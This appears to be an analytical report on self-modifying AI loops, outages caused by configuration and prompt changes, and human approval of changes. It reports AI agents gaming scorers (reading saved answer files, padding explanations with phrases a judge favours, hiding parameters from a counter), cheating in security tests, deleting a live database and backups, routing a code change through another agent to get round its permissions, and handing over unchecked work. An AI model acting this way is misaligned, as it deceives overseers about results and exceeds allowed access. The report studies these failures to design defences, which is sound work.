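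In a contract-review test, agents found saved results from earlier runs that included the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to those files. A mistake in the test set exposed them, because they passed a case that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

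Another loop learned to add stock phrases to the agent's explanations. This raised the share that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts.

Errors in the reference answers can do more damage in an optimisation loop than in a single test. In one case, an import error had labelled some non-compliant contracts as compliant. The agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the scorer marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

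Wahi concludes that a model's verdict should be advisory and that fixed checks should be able to overrule it. Such checks stopped or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. Six of these had passed the first mechanical checks and won a model reviewer's approval but performed worse when the system reran the tasks, so reading a proposed prompt is evidently a poor way to predict what it will do. One of the six cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

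The count of 13 is slightly high because it includes the empty instructions, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught. Wahi also reports that four rounds of rewriting a judge's criteria achieved nothing, while making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 46.3% at the start to 51.9%, or three more matches across 54 codebases. The study used one family of models, mostly on sets of fewer than 20 cases, and had no comparison group. It shows that these failures happen in working systems, but not how often.

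### Loopholes in the Infinity Machine

The Infinity Machine keeps its scorers where its agents can't edit them, but the agents still gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within one round.

One task was to build the smallest possible model that could add two ten-digit numbers. The agents honestly reached five parameters, then got the count down to one by moving the other four into code that the counter ignored. In a quantum computing task, the formula for partial credit gave an unconfirmed near miss a higher score than a confirmed solution.

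The other two cases came from a search for planets, which slightly dim a star's light when they pass in front of it. Agents first claimed dips several times larger than the star's entire brightness, which were glitches in the data. After Ganesan tightened the rules, an agent noticed that the new scorer did not limit how many one-off events it would reward, and submitted 240 of them.

In the main research campaigns, 39 of 104 runs scored higher than their starting solution. In eight of those 39, some or all of the gain came from flaws in a scorer that Ganesan later had to fix.

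In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the loophole, one in its working notes and the other when asked what a reviewer might object to. Ganesan therefore recommends reading the notes, which is sensible and takes little effort, but agents don't always recognise what they have done. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which all five models took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards, they called this wrong less than half the time.

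### A loop in which reward hacking fell

The best contrary evidence comes from Weco AI, the same company that produced *SpecBench*. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a task and is given only a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the research agent's final solutions do better on private data, averaged over all the tasks.

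An inner agent gains nothing by gaming its public score unless the trick also works on the private data. Each version gets the same budget, so none can win by having a larger one.

In eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

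Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a type of task that the outer loop hadn't used. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. They counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself and then either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed.

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Combinations out of 38 |
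|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| After 47 rewrites | 39% | 15 |
| After 85 rewrites (final agent) | 32% | 12 |
| Engineers' agent | 39% | 15 |

The steady fall in reward hacking is encouraging because the selection rule didn't take it into account. It shows that a longer run of self-modification doesn't have to make gaming worse. But the numbers are small. The final agent beat the engineers' version by three combinations, and the same kernel may appear in more than one of them.

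The experiment also can't show that separating the scores caused the fall, because there was no parallel run that selected rewrites by public score. But the separation seems to have affected which rewrites the loop kept. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop using that score might have accepted them.

Another possible cause is that the loop had added a reminder to the agent's prompts that private data would determine its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Such instructions can help, but they aren't a complete defence. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that the strictest of several warnings reduced cheating on security exercises from 33.0% to 8.5%.

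The inner agent never sees the private score, but the outer loop optimises it directly and could eventually learn to exploit its flaws. The four outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of real improvement than the rise to 0.778.

### How much models differ

Cheating rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan published rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

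These rates include overstepping a boundary as well as gaming a score, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

A low exploit rate is less reassuring in a loop than in a single task. If 0.8% of a proposer's candidates exploit the scorer and the candidates are independent, a loop that tries 100 of them has a 55% chance of producing at least one exploit. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%. The exploit may get the highest score, so the gate will tend to select it. The rate in a real loop could be much lower or higher than in Gray Swan's scenarios, but the gate would still favor exploits that score highly.

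### What a protected scorer can and can't prevent

Keeping the scorer outside the edit scope stops a loop from deleting the emails it gets wrong or lowering the pass mark. But hardly any of the cases above involved editing the scorer. In all four of Ganesan's cases, the scorer was already outside the edit scope.

Protection against editing also doesn't stop an agent from reading the answers, as Wahi's agents did. The expected results, and any saved copies of them, must be stored where the agent can't read them. Even then, an agent can find out what the scorer rewards by trying things and watching the score, which is how a loop can learn which phrases a judge scores highly.

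A protected scorer can also be wrong. In one of Ganesan's later runs, an agent wrote the scorer for a task about sorting with as few comparisons as possible, and accidentally reversed the scale. A solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, and the known record of 180 scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have treated it as worse. An automatic validation, a hostile review by another agent and an independent check of the final result all missed the error.

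AIDE² shows that locking the scorer also has a drawback. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the loop patched the agent to prevent this. The repair was legitimate and useful. But an agent that can change how a scoring script runs could also change it in its own favour, so it is safer to let the agent report the fault and have someone else repair it.

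Testing the scorer beforehand on examples of known quality would reveal many of these faults. Ganesan suggests checking that better examples get higher scores, which would have caught the reversed scale. The clinic could try three calendar entries, one with the right date, one with the wrong date and one with both. If the entry with both dates scores as well as the correct one, the clinic needs to fix its scorer before starting the loop.

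## Can a change to configuration or a prompt do as much harm as a change to code?

It can, and some of the best-documented outages of recent years began with a change to settings. This matters for self-modifying loops because many organisations check settings and prompts less strictly than code. Salesforce, for instance, merges changes to its bots' settings without human review. Organisations usually reason that a setting only selects among things the code can already do, so it should be safe if the code has passed its tests.

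### A setting that exposed a fault in the code

On 19 July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed its customers' Windows machines. The Stack reported that the update had crashed over 8.5 million machines by the time the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. It took ten days to bring about 99% of the Windows installations back online.

The update was a configuration file containing new rules for spotting attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes different release processes for code and detection rules. New code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules only had to pass a program called the Content Validator before they went to customers, with no staged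 rollout.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the code. A type of rule introduced that February had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed because every test and every early rule had a wildcard in field 21, which matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. One of the July rules had a real criterion in that field. The validator passed it because it was built on the wrong assumption that 21 values would be available. On customers' machines, the software tried to read the missing 21st value, and Windows crashed.

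Engineers wrote the rule, and a program approved it. The strict process for code had also missed the fault, because all 12 of its automated test cases used the wildcard. A new setting can make tested code do something that no test has covered, so testing the code doesn't ensure that the setting is safe.

CrowdStrike had also relied on the good record of four earlier rules of the same type. Standing approval is often based on this kind of record, but none of the four rules had used field 21, so their success was no evidence about that field.

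The company corrected the number of values, made the software check for a mismatch before reading, and began testing every new rule. It also began releasing rules in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. Staging would probably have helped most. Machines crashed the next time Windows sent a certain kind of routine notification, so releasing the rule to a small group first would have revealed the problem quickly.

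### Two programs changing the same record

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is closer to automated self-modification, because programs made the harmful changes without anyone approving them. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of records in the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. People couldn't realistically approve every update to those records.

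According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly wrote plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently so that updates could continue if one copy failed.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then began applying it unusually slowly. While it worked, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every numerical address from the record. This left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked further automatic updates, so people had to repair it by hand.

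The old plan had been valid when the Planner produced it, and the clean-up was meant to delete old plans, so nobody had written a bad setting. The check failed because it ran only once, at the start, and its result was out of date by the time the Enactor changed the record. A self-modifying agent could have the same problem if it tested a change against one version of a system and installed it after another program had altered that system. The agent should repeat the test immediately before installing the change.

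AWS restored the DNS records in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. The system that manages AWS's servers had built up a backlog it couldn't clear, and engineers had no established procedure for fixing it. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because network settings had not yet reached some new servers. Engineers eventually switched off these automatic removals. The outage also disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

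AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail. That kind of limit would also suit AI loops, because it restricts the damage even when nobody knows in advance which automatic change will be wrong.

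### A file that a program wrote every five minutes

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products uses a model to estimate how likely each visitor is to be a bot. The model reads a file listing about 60 characteristics of web traffic. In November 2025, a program rebuilt this file from a database every five minutes and sent it to every machine on the network.

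On 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on that database, which made a second set of tables visible to the program (Cloudflare, 2025). The program's query didn't specify which set to use, so the new file contained many duplicates. The file exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200 entries, and the software crashed. According to ThousandEyes, the affected services included X, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

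People at Cloudflare changed permissions, which caused a program to generate a bad configuration file. Cloudflare didn't check the file properly before release because it trusted files from its own systems more than files from users.

Cloudflare had rolled out the permissions change gradually, but this made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, the program queried either an updated part of the database or an old one, so the network kept failing and recovering. The team first suspected an attack. The gradual rollout also didn't limit the damage, because each bad file still went to the whole network at once.

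Some customers used an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked likely bots therefore turned away real people, and checking only for error messages would not have revealed the problem.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, after staff hurried out a change to a security tool to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. The change disrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. In *Code Orange* (2025), the company admitted that it had released software in stages, with automatic rollback, but had sent configuration changes worldwide within seconds. It decided to release configuration changes the same way as software.

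By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration gradually, monitors the network and reverses a change if something goes wrong. If a machine receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. But the company had another outage in February, while the work was under way. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic attribute it to a change in how Cloudflare manages customers' internet addresses.

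CrowdStrike and Cloudflare used the faster route because attackers change their methods quickly, and a defence that arrives a day late may be useless. This is a good argument against sending every rule to a weekly committee, but a much weaker one against a short staged rollout. Cloudflare's first automated test detected the November fault three minutes after customers began seeing errors. Waiting ten minutes with the file on 1% of machines would have delayed protection only slightly, and Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release is "rarely necessary".

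### The changes to Grok's prompt

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but this change had bypassed it. The company promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts. It didn't identify who had made the change. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted. A review rule is clearly not enough if people can still change the live prompt without following it.

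Late on 7 July, a code update to software connected to Grok added old instructions to the bot's prompt. Over the next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI found the responsible lines through ablation, which means removing parts of a prompt and observing what changes. One line told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Many reviewers would probably have accepted those two. xAI concluded that they had made Grok follow the lead of extremist posts.

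Reviewing edits to the prompt file might not have helped, because a code update had added the text. xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and added checks before release. In such cases, a program can usefully compare the text that the model actually receives with the approved version and block any unexplained difference. It can do this without interpreting the instructions.

The code update may not fully explain the incident. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had changed the public prompt a few days earlier, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI made that change openly, so the incident may have involved a deliberate decision as well as an accident.

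An experiment by the *New York Times* suggests that prompt changes can alter political answers. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions to xAI's Grok using prompts from different dates. With the May prompt, Grok refused to say whether the left or right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the July prompt, it made a claim. The reporters ran this comparison from outside the company, so xAI could run something similar before each release.

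### Why prompts are harder to test than settings

A program can often reject a bad setting before anyone uses it. Type checking confirms that a value is the right kind, such as a number for a time limit. Other checks can confirm that a number is within range or that a file has the right number of fields. If a technician at the clinic enters "UKK" as the region, the software can reject it. But these checks can't detect that "patients write the month first" is the wrong instruction for British patients, because any text is a valid prompt.

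Changes to prompts also have less predictable side effects, because a language model processes the whole prompt each time it replies. A line about dates might affect how the clinic's assistant answers a complaint. Because replies vary between runs, one good answer before a change and one bad answer after it are little evidence that the change made the assistant worse.

Claude Code allows a rare comparison of changes to settings, code and prompts in the same product. In spring 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

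| Change | Layer | Time live in 2026 | Result of checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default, to shorten waiting times | Setting | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle | Code | 26 March to 10 April | Passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test |
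| A limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in final replies | Prompt | 16 to 20 April | No decline over several weeks of tests |

The setting worked as intended, but Anthropic misjudged what users wanted. Strict control of code didn't catch the bug, which took more than a week to trace. The prompt line was meant to make the model less wordy, but it also made the model's coding worse. Anthropic discovered this only after the release, when it removed lines from the prompt and ran a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop.

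A decline of this size is hard to detect. If a change lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, a simple comparison would need about 2,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. On the clinic's 50 emails, three percentage points is one or two bookings. Anthropic had reports of problems from early March but at first couldn't easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

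Such a decline may not trigger an automatic rollback either. The crashes at Cloudflare caused a sudden rise in server errors, whereas a slightly worse coding agent still returns an answer. Monitoring prompt changes therefore requires checking the quality of the answers, which takes longer and usually involves people or another language model.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions). It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. For any change that might make the agent less capable, it promises a longer trial period and a gradual release. Prompt optimisers such as GEPA make these checks more important because they produce long prompts, which have many more places where side effects could go unnoticed.

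### Incidents involving AI agents

People or conventional programs made nearly all of the changes described so far. The incidents are strong evidence that settings and prompts need serious controls, but they don't show that AI loops make worse changes than people do. They also can't show which layer is most dangerous, because companies publish detailed accounts of spectacular failures while nobody counts the thousands of harmless changes.

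There is less evidence about AI agents, and it is more disputed. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, and says that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

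Both explanations could be true, since the agent may have chosen a drastic repair and the permissions may have allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have caused the same interruption. But permissions are part of the configuration, so this is another case of a bad setting doing harm. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that lasted six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had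 taken from an outdated internal wiki.

In April, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 did more damage at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. It deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. The agent deleted data rather than changing configuration, but the case shows why backups needed for rollback must be kept where an agent cannot change or delete them.

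AI can also contribute to an outage without making the change that causes it. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, links some of the outages of November 2026 to patches for security flaws that AI had found. Technical staff rushed to install the patches, some of which caused failures.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to cause stranger failures as companies give them more responsibility for keeping systems running. Hochstein compares these agents to automatic control software, but considers them the most complex software people have ever built. The AWS outage gives some support to this concern, since it involved much simpler programs interacting in a way nobody had anticipated.

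The software developer Boris Tane, whose proposal Hochstein discusses, wants agents to respond to faults first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. An agent might have repaired DynamoDB's empty record sooner than AWS's engineers did. But it would have needed permission to change DNS records, and a mistake with that permission could have caused another outage.

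## What does a person's approval of each change add, and where do AI companies still require it?

Someone who approves a change may have read it closely or only glanced at the title. Several kinds of research are relevant to how much approval helps, starting with surveys of the boards that approve other teams' work.

### Approval from outside the team

DORA, a research programme on software delivery now part of Google, surveys a large number of software professionals nearly every year. Respondents report how often their team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes fail and how quickly the team recovers. DORA then looks for practices that are associated with good or bad results.

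In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used this data to compare ways of approving changes. Teams with no approval process, or with review by colleagues, did better than teams that needed a manager or board outside the team to sign off. Outside approval correlated with slower releases and recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report, with about 1,000 new respondents, again found no evidence that formal outside approval lowered the failure rate. Organisations that required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers.

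That last figure partly measures the delay itself, since slow releases are part of what makes a team a low performer. The surveys also can't show what causes what. A board may slow a good team, or managers may create boards because their systems keep breaking. And respondents choose their failure rate from broad ranges, so a small benefit from approval would be easy to miss.

Still, the result is plausible, because a board usually sees a summary of the change, often days after somebody wrote it, and its members may never have worked on the code.

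DORA's 2023 report looked at review within teams and found that those with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance. The 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% drop in release stability, and suggested that AI leads people to make larger changes. The 2025 report linked AI use to higher output, but still to less stable releases.

### How many faults reviewers find

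Colleagues who know the code are in a better position to judge a change than a board is, but they also miss a lot. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson et al. (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better.

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) asked people at Microsoft why they review code, and the most common answer was to find defects. But only about one in seven of the review comments they sampled concerned a defect, while a larger share suggested tidier code. Reviews also helped colleagues learn how the code worked, which is useful when something breaks later.

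*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh et al., 2014) studied three open-source projects. It estimated that a component had up to two extra defects after release if many of its changes had skipped review, and up to five extra if reviewers had taken little part. These are correlations, but they suggest that approving a change without reading it adds much less than a real review.

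Cohen (2006), in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers caught fewer faults per line when they read more than about 400 lines at once or faster than about 500 lines an hour. Cohen's company, SmartBear, sells review software, and reviewers may read faster when the code is easy. But it would be surprising if there were no limit to how much code people can review well at once, or how fast.

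A loop that makes 50 changes of 100 lines each in a day would give its reviewer ten hours of reading, even at the faster speed of 500 lines an hour. If a rule required a person to approve every change, the reviewer could still follow it by clicking "approve" 50 times without reading the code.

### Approving work that nobody has checked

Even a careful reviewer needs to know what has already been checked. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, studied how often a coding agent hands over work it hasn't checked since its last edit. Their data came from 45 sessions in which Khan, who works at Intel, used the Copilot agent in the code editor VS Code for ordinary work between April and October 2026.

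They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human instruction to the next. In 893 episodes the agent changed code. A rule-based program then looked for any kind of check after the last edit, such as running the changed program or opening the web page in a browser. It found none in 224 episodes, or 25.1%.

Khan inspected random samples of the program's verdicts without seeing the overall result. In the samples, 83.3% of the "unverified" labels and 96.7% of the "verified" labels were right. The corrected share is therefore

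0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234,

or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent was even less careful with its own to-do lists. Of 322 items that it marked as complete after editing files, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark.

A person received the work at the end of every episode, but the logs don't record what the person did next. If Khan tested a change by hand outside the agent, the episode still counts as unverified. The study measures how often the agent handed over unchecked work, but not how often somebody accepted it without checking. It also covers only one developer and one product, and running a check doesn't prove that the code was correct.

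The unverified share also depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the program gave an unverified share of 42.1%, largely because it didn't recognise informal checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks the agent ran.

Most of the loops described earlier test every candidate by design, so they don't have this gap. The gap matters more for agents that work in conversation with a developer, where "done" can mean only that the agent has stopped making edits. A team could close much of the gap with a program that blocks approval until a test has run after the last edit.

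### A fault that people noticed and the metrics missed

The best-known argument for human judgement comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The change made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. The automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI decided to go ahead because of the good test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

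The update changed the model's weights through further training, but the decision to release it was much like the decision at any gate. No statistical test on the existing scores, however strict, would have helped, because none of those scores measured what went wrong. The testers noticed the problem because they were using the model and could react to anything it did.

However, people did approve this release. They knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the metrics. OpenAI had no rule that let a vague worry delay a launch. It promised one afterwards, saying that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the metrics were good.

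Such hunches are also hard to judge in general, because testers probably feel that something is off about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI didn't publish how often that happens. A company that held back every update its testers doubted would release very little. In this case, OpenAI could have asked the testers to describe what bothered them and then written a test for it, which would have taken a few days and might have shown whether they were right.

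### Which changes at Anthropic need a person

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how it approves changes. Its coding agent, Claude Code, is a harness around the company's Claude models, and Claude writes about 90% of that harness, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). A change to the harness that Claude writes and no person approves is automated self-modification, even if an engineer asked for the feature.

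Anthropic wanted to reduce human review because of the volume of changes. In its main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If each took ten minutes to review, 30,000 changes a day would require 625 people reviewing for eight hours each.

On the Claude Code team, a change first goes through tests, a review by several Claude agents and a separate security review. A classifier then sorts the change by risk to determine whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The team's goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, so a second person may never look at the change.

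Some changes always need somebody's approval:

- The system prompt and the core code have named owners, who must approve any change to them. Two members of the team, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, explained this in an interview that Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.
- Billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests need a person as well, as the developer who writes as paddo (2026) notes in *Claude Reviewing Claude*.
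- Security-sensitive code should go to experts in that area, and questions of legal risk to a lawyer, writes the team's engineering director, Fung (2026), in *Running an AI-native engineering org*.
- Elsewhere in the company, entire codebases have strict human approval, according to Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

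The list is sensible. A mistake in billing costs customers money, and a broken updater could prevent the team from sending out a fix. Anyone who can change the test files can weaken every later check. The system prompt affects everything the agent does, and an edit to it had made Claude Code worse three months before the interview. When Willison asked whether the team could be sure a prompt change was an improvement, Wu said they didn't have complete confidence, even with large sets of tests.

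In the outer layers of the product, by contrast, Wu said that Claude now reviews many changes alone, after a transition of more than six months. At first, people reviewed everything alongside Claude. The team stopped requiring a human reviewer for certain files when Claude was catching 100% of the issues in them.

This is a good way to decide, because it compares the automated reviewer with the people it replaces on the same code. But a perfect record on a small sample is weak evidence. Even if the reviewer has caught all of 100 known faults, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%. The comparison also counts only the faults that somebody found. Once people stop reading those files, the comparison gets no new data, so the team could miss a later decline in the reviewer's performance.

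Clinton describes a partial remedy. Anthropic logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted toward risky changes. New AI reviewers start in a "shadow mode", where they can comment but a person still approves each change. Staff also add malicious changes to the queue to test whether the reviewers notice them.

### A change that a person stopped

Clinton also gives an example of what human review can catch. Anthropic has an agent that investigates alerts from its live systems. It can read logs, write documents and post in the company's Slack channels, but it can't change code. After an upgrade to a newer model, it used Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. Nobody had told it to do this, and the attempt stopped at a human review.

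The fix may have been perfectly good, but the permissions were based on the false assumption that an agent without access to the code couldn't change it. Having a person approve every change has an advantage over rules written in advance, because the approver doesn't need to foresee every way a change might be made.

A program could have provided the same protection by refusing any change that began with the alert agent, but only if somebody had thought of that case. Clinton concludes that an agent's limits have to include which other agents it can reach. This is one incident that the company chose to share, and it doesn't show how often a person at the same approval step has approved a change without checking it properly.

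### What the company's figures measure

Anthropic began selling its automated code reviewer in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's own pull requests getting substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the reviewer. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those under 50 lines. It also flagged a single-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a live service from authenticating anyone. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

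So the machine comments on far more changes than people did. The number of comments that prevented a failure is unknown. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but an engineer in a hurry can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

According to Clinton, the automated checks that Anthropic now runs would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so the new checks are a real improvement. The figure can't show that human reviewers are unnecessary, because it leaves out the faults they caught before those faults could cause incidents.

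The same problem affects the Claude Code team's tests for its reviewer. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to an evaluation set, and paddo reports that the team drops any new version of the reviewer that doesn't score higher on this set. This is useful, and few teams test their reviewers at all, but the set consists of faults that got through. A reviewer could learn to catch these reliably and still miss ordinary mistakes that a colleague would have spotted at once.

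Wang reports that between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts still rose by a fifth. The share also leaves out any bad changes that the team repaired with another change instead of reverting, and newer models may have written better code. The trend is good news for Anthropic's process, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reviewing.

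All these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the reviewer. Anthropic also reports that one of its customers, the software company Intercom, approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. According to Clinton, Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Companies that got bad results from automatic approval have less reason to publish them.

### When every reviewer is the same model

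Outside evidence about Claude's reviews is rough, but one objection is serious. paddo points out that in Anthropic's process, the agents that look for bugs, the agents that vote on the findings and the security reviewer are all Claude. If one has a blind spot, the others probably share it.

Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss about one serious fault in 3,000. If they always made the same mistakes, the five together would miss 20%, as many as one reviewer alone.

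Clinton argues that Anthropic's review agents don't share blind spots, because each has a narrow task and its own context. This separation should help when a single reviewer would have overlooked something through lack of attention, but it helps much less when the model can't recognize a pattern as dangerous. In paddo's tests on real changes, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

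paddo also went through five weeks of logs for cases in which another company's model had reviewed a change after Claude. There were 51 such reviews. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the software counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files.

These numbers probably overstate the problem. The 29 reviews cover only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of them. Some of the bugs were new, because programmers had edited the code between the two reviews. Claude also ran at medium effort, and a second review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. paddo fairly calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark". Adding a reviewer from a different company is still an easy precaution,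 and Anthropic could readily test it on its own incidents.

More rounds of review are not always better. One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights another claim in the team's October account, that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Few people who work on large programs ever had one. The headline turns this description of the team into a claim about what anybody needs, which is a separate question.

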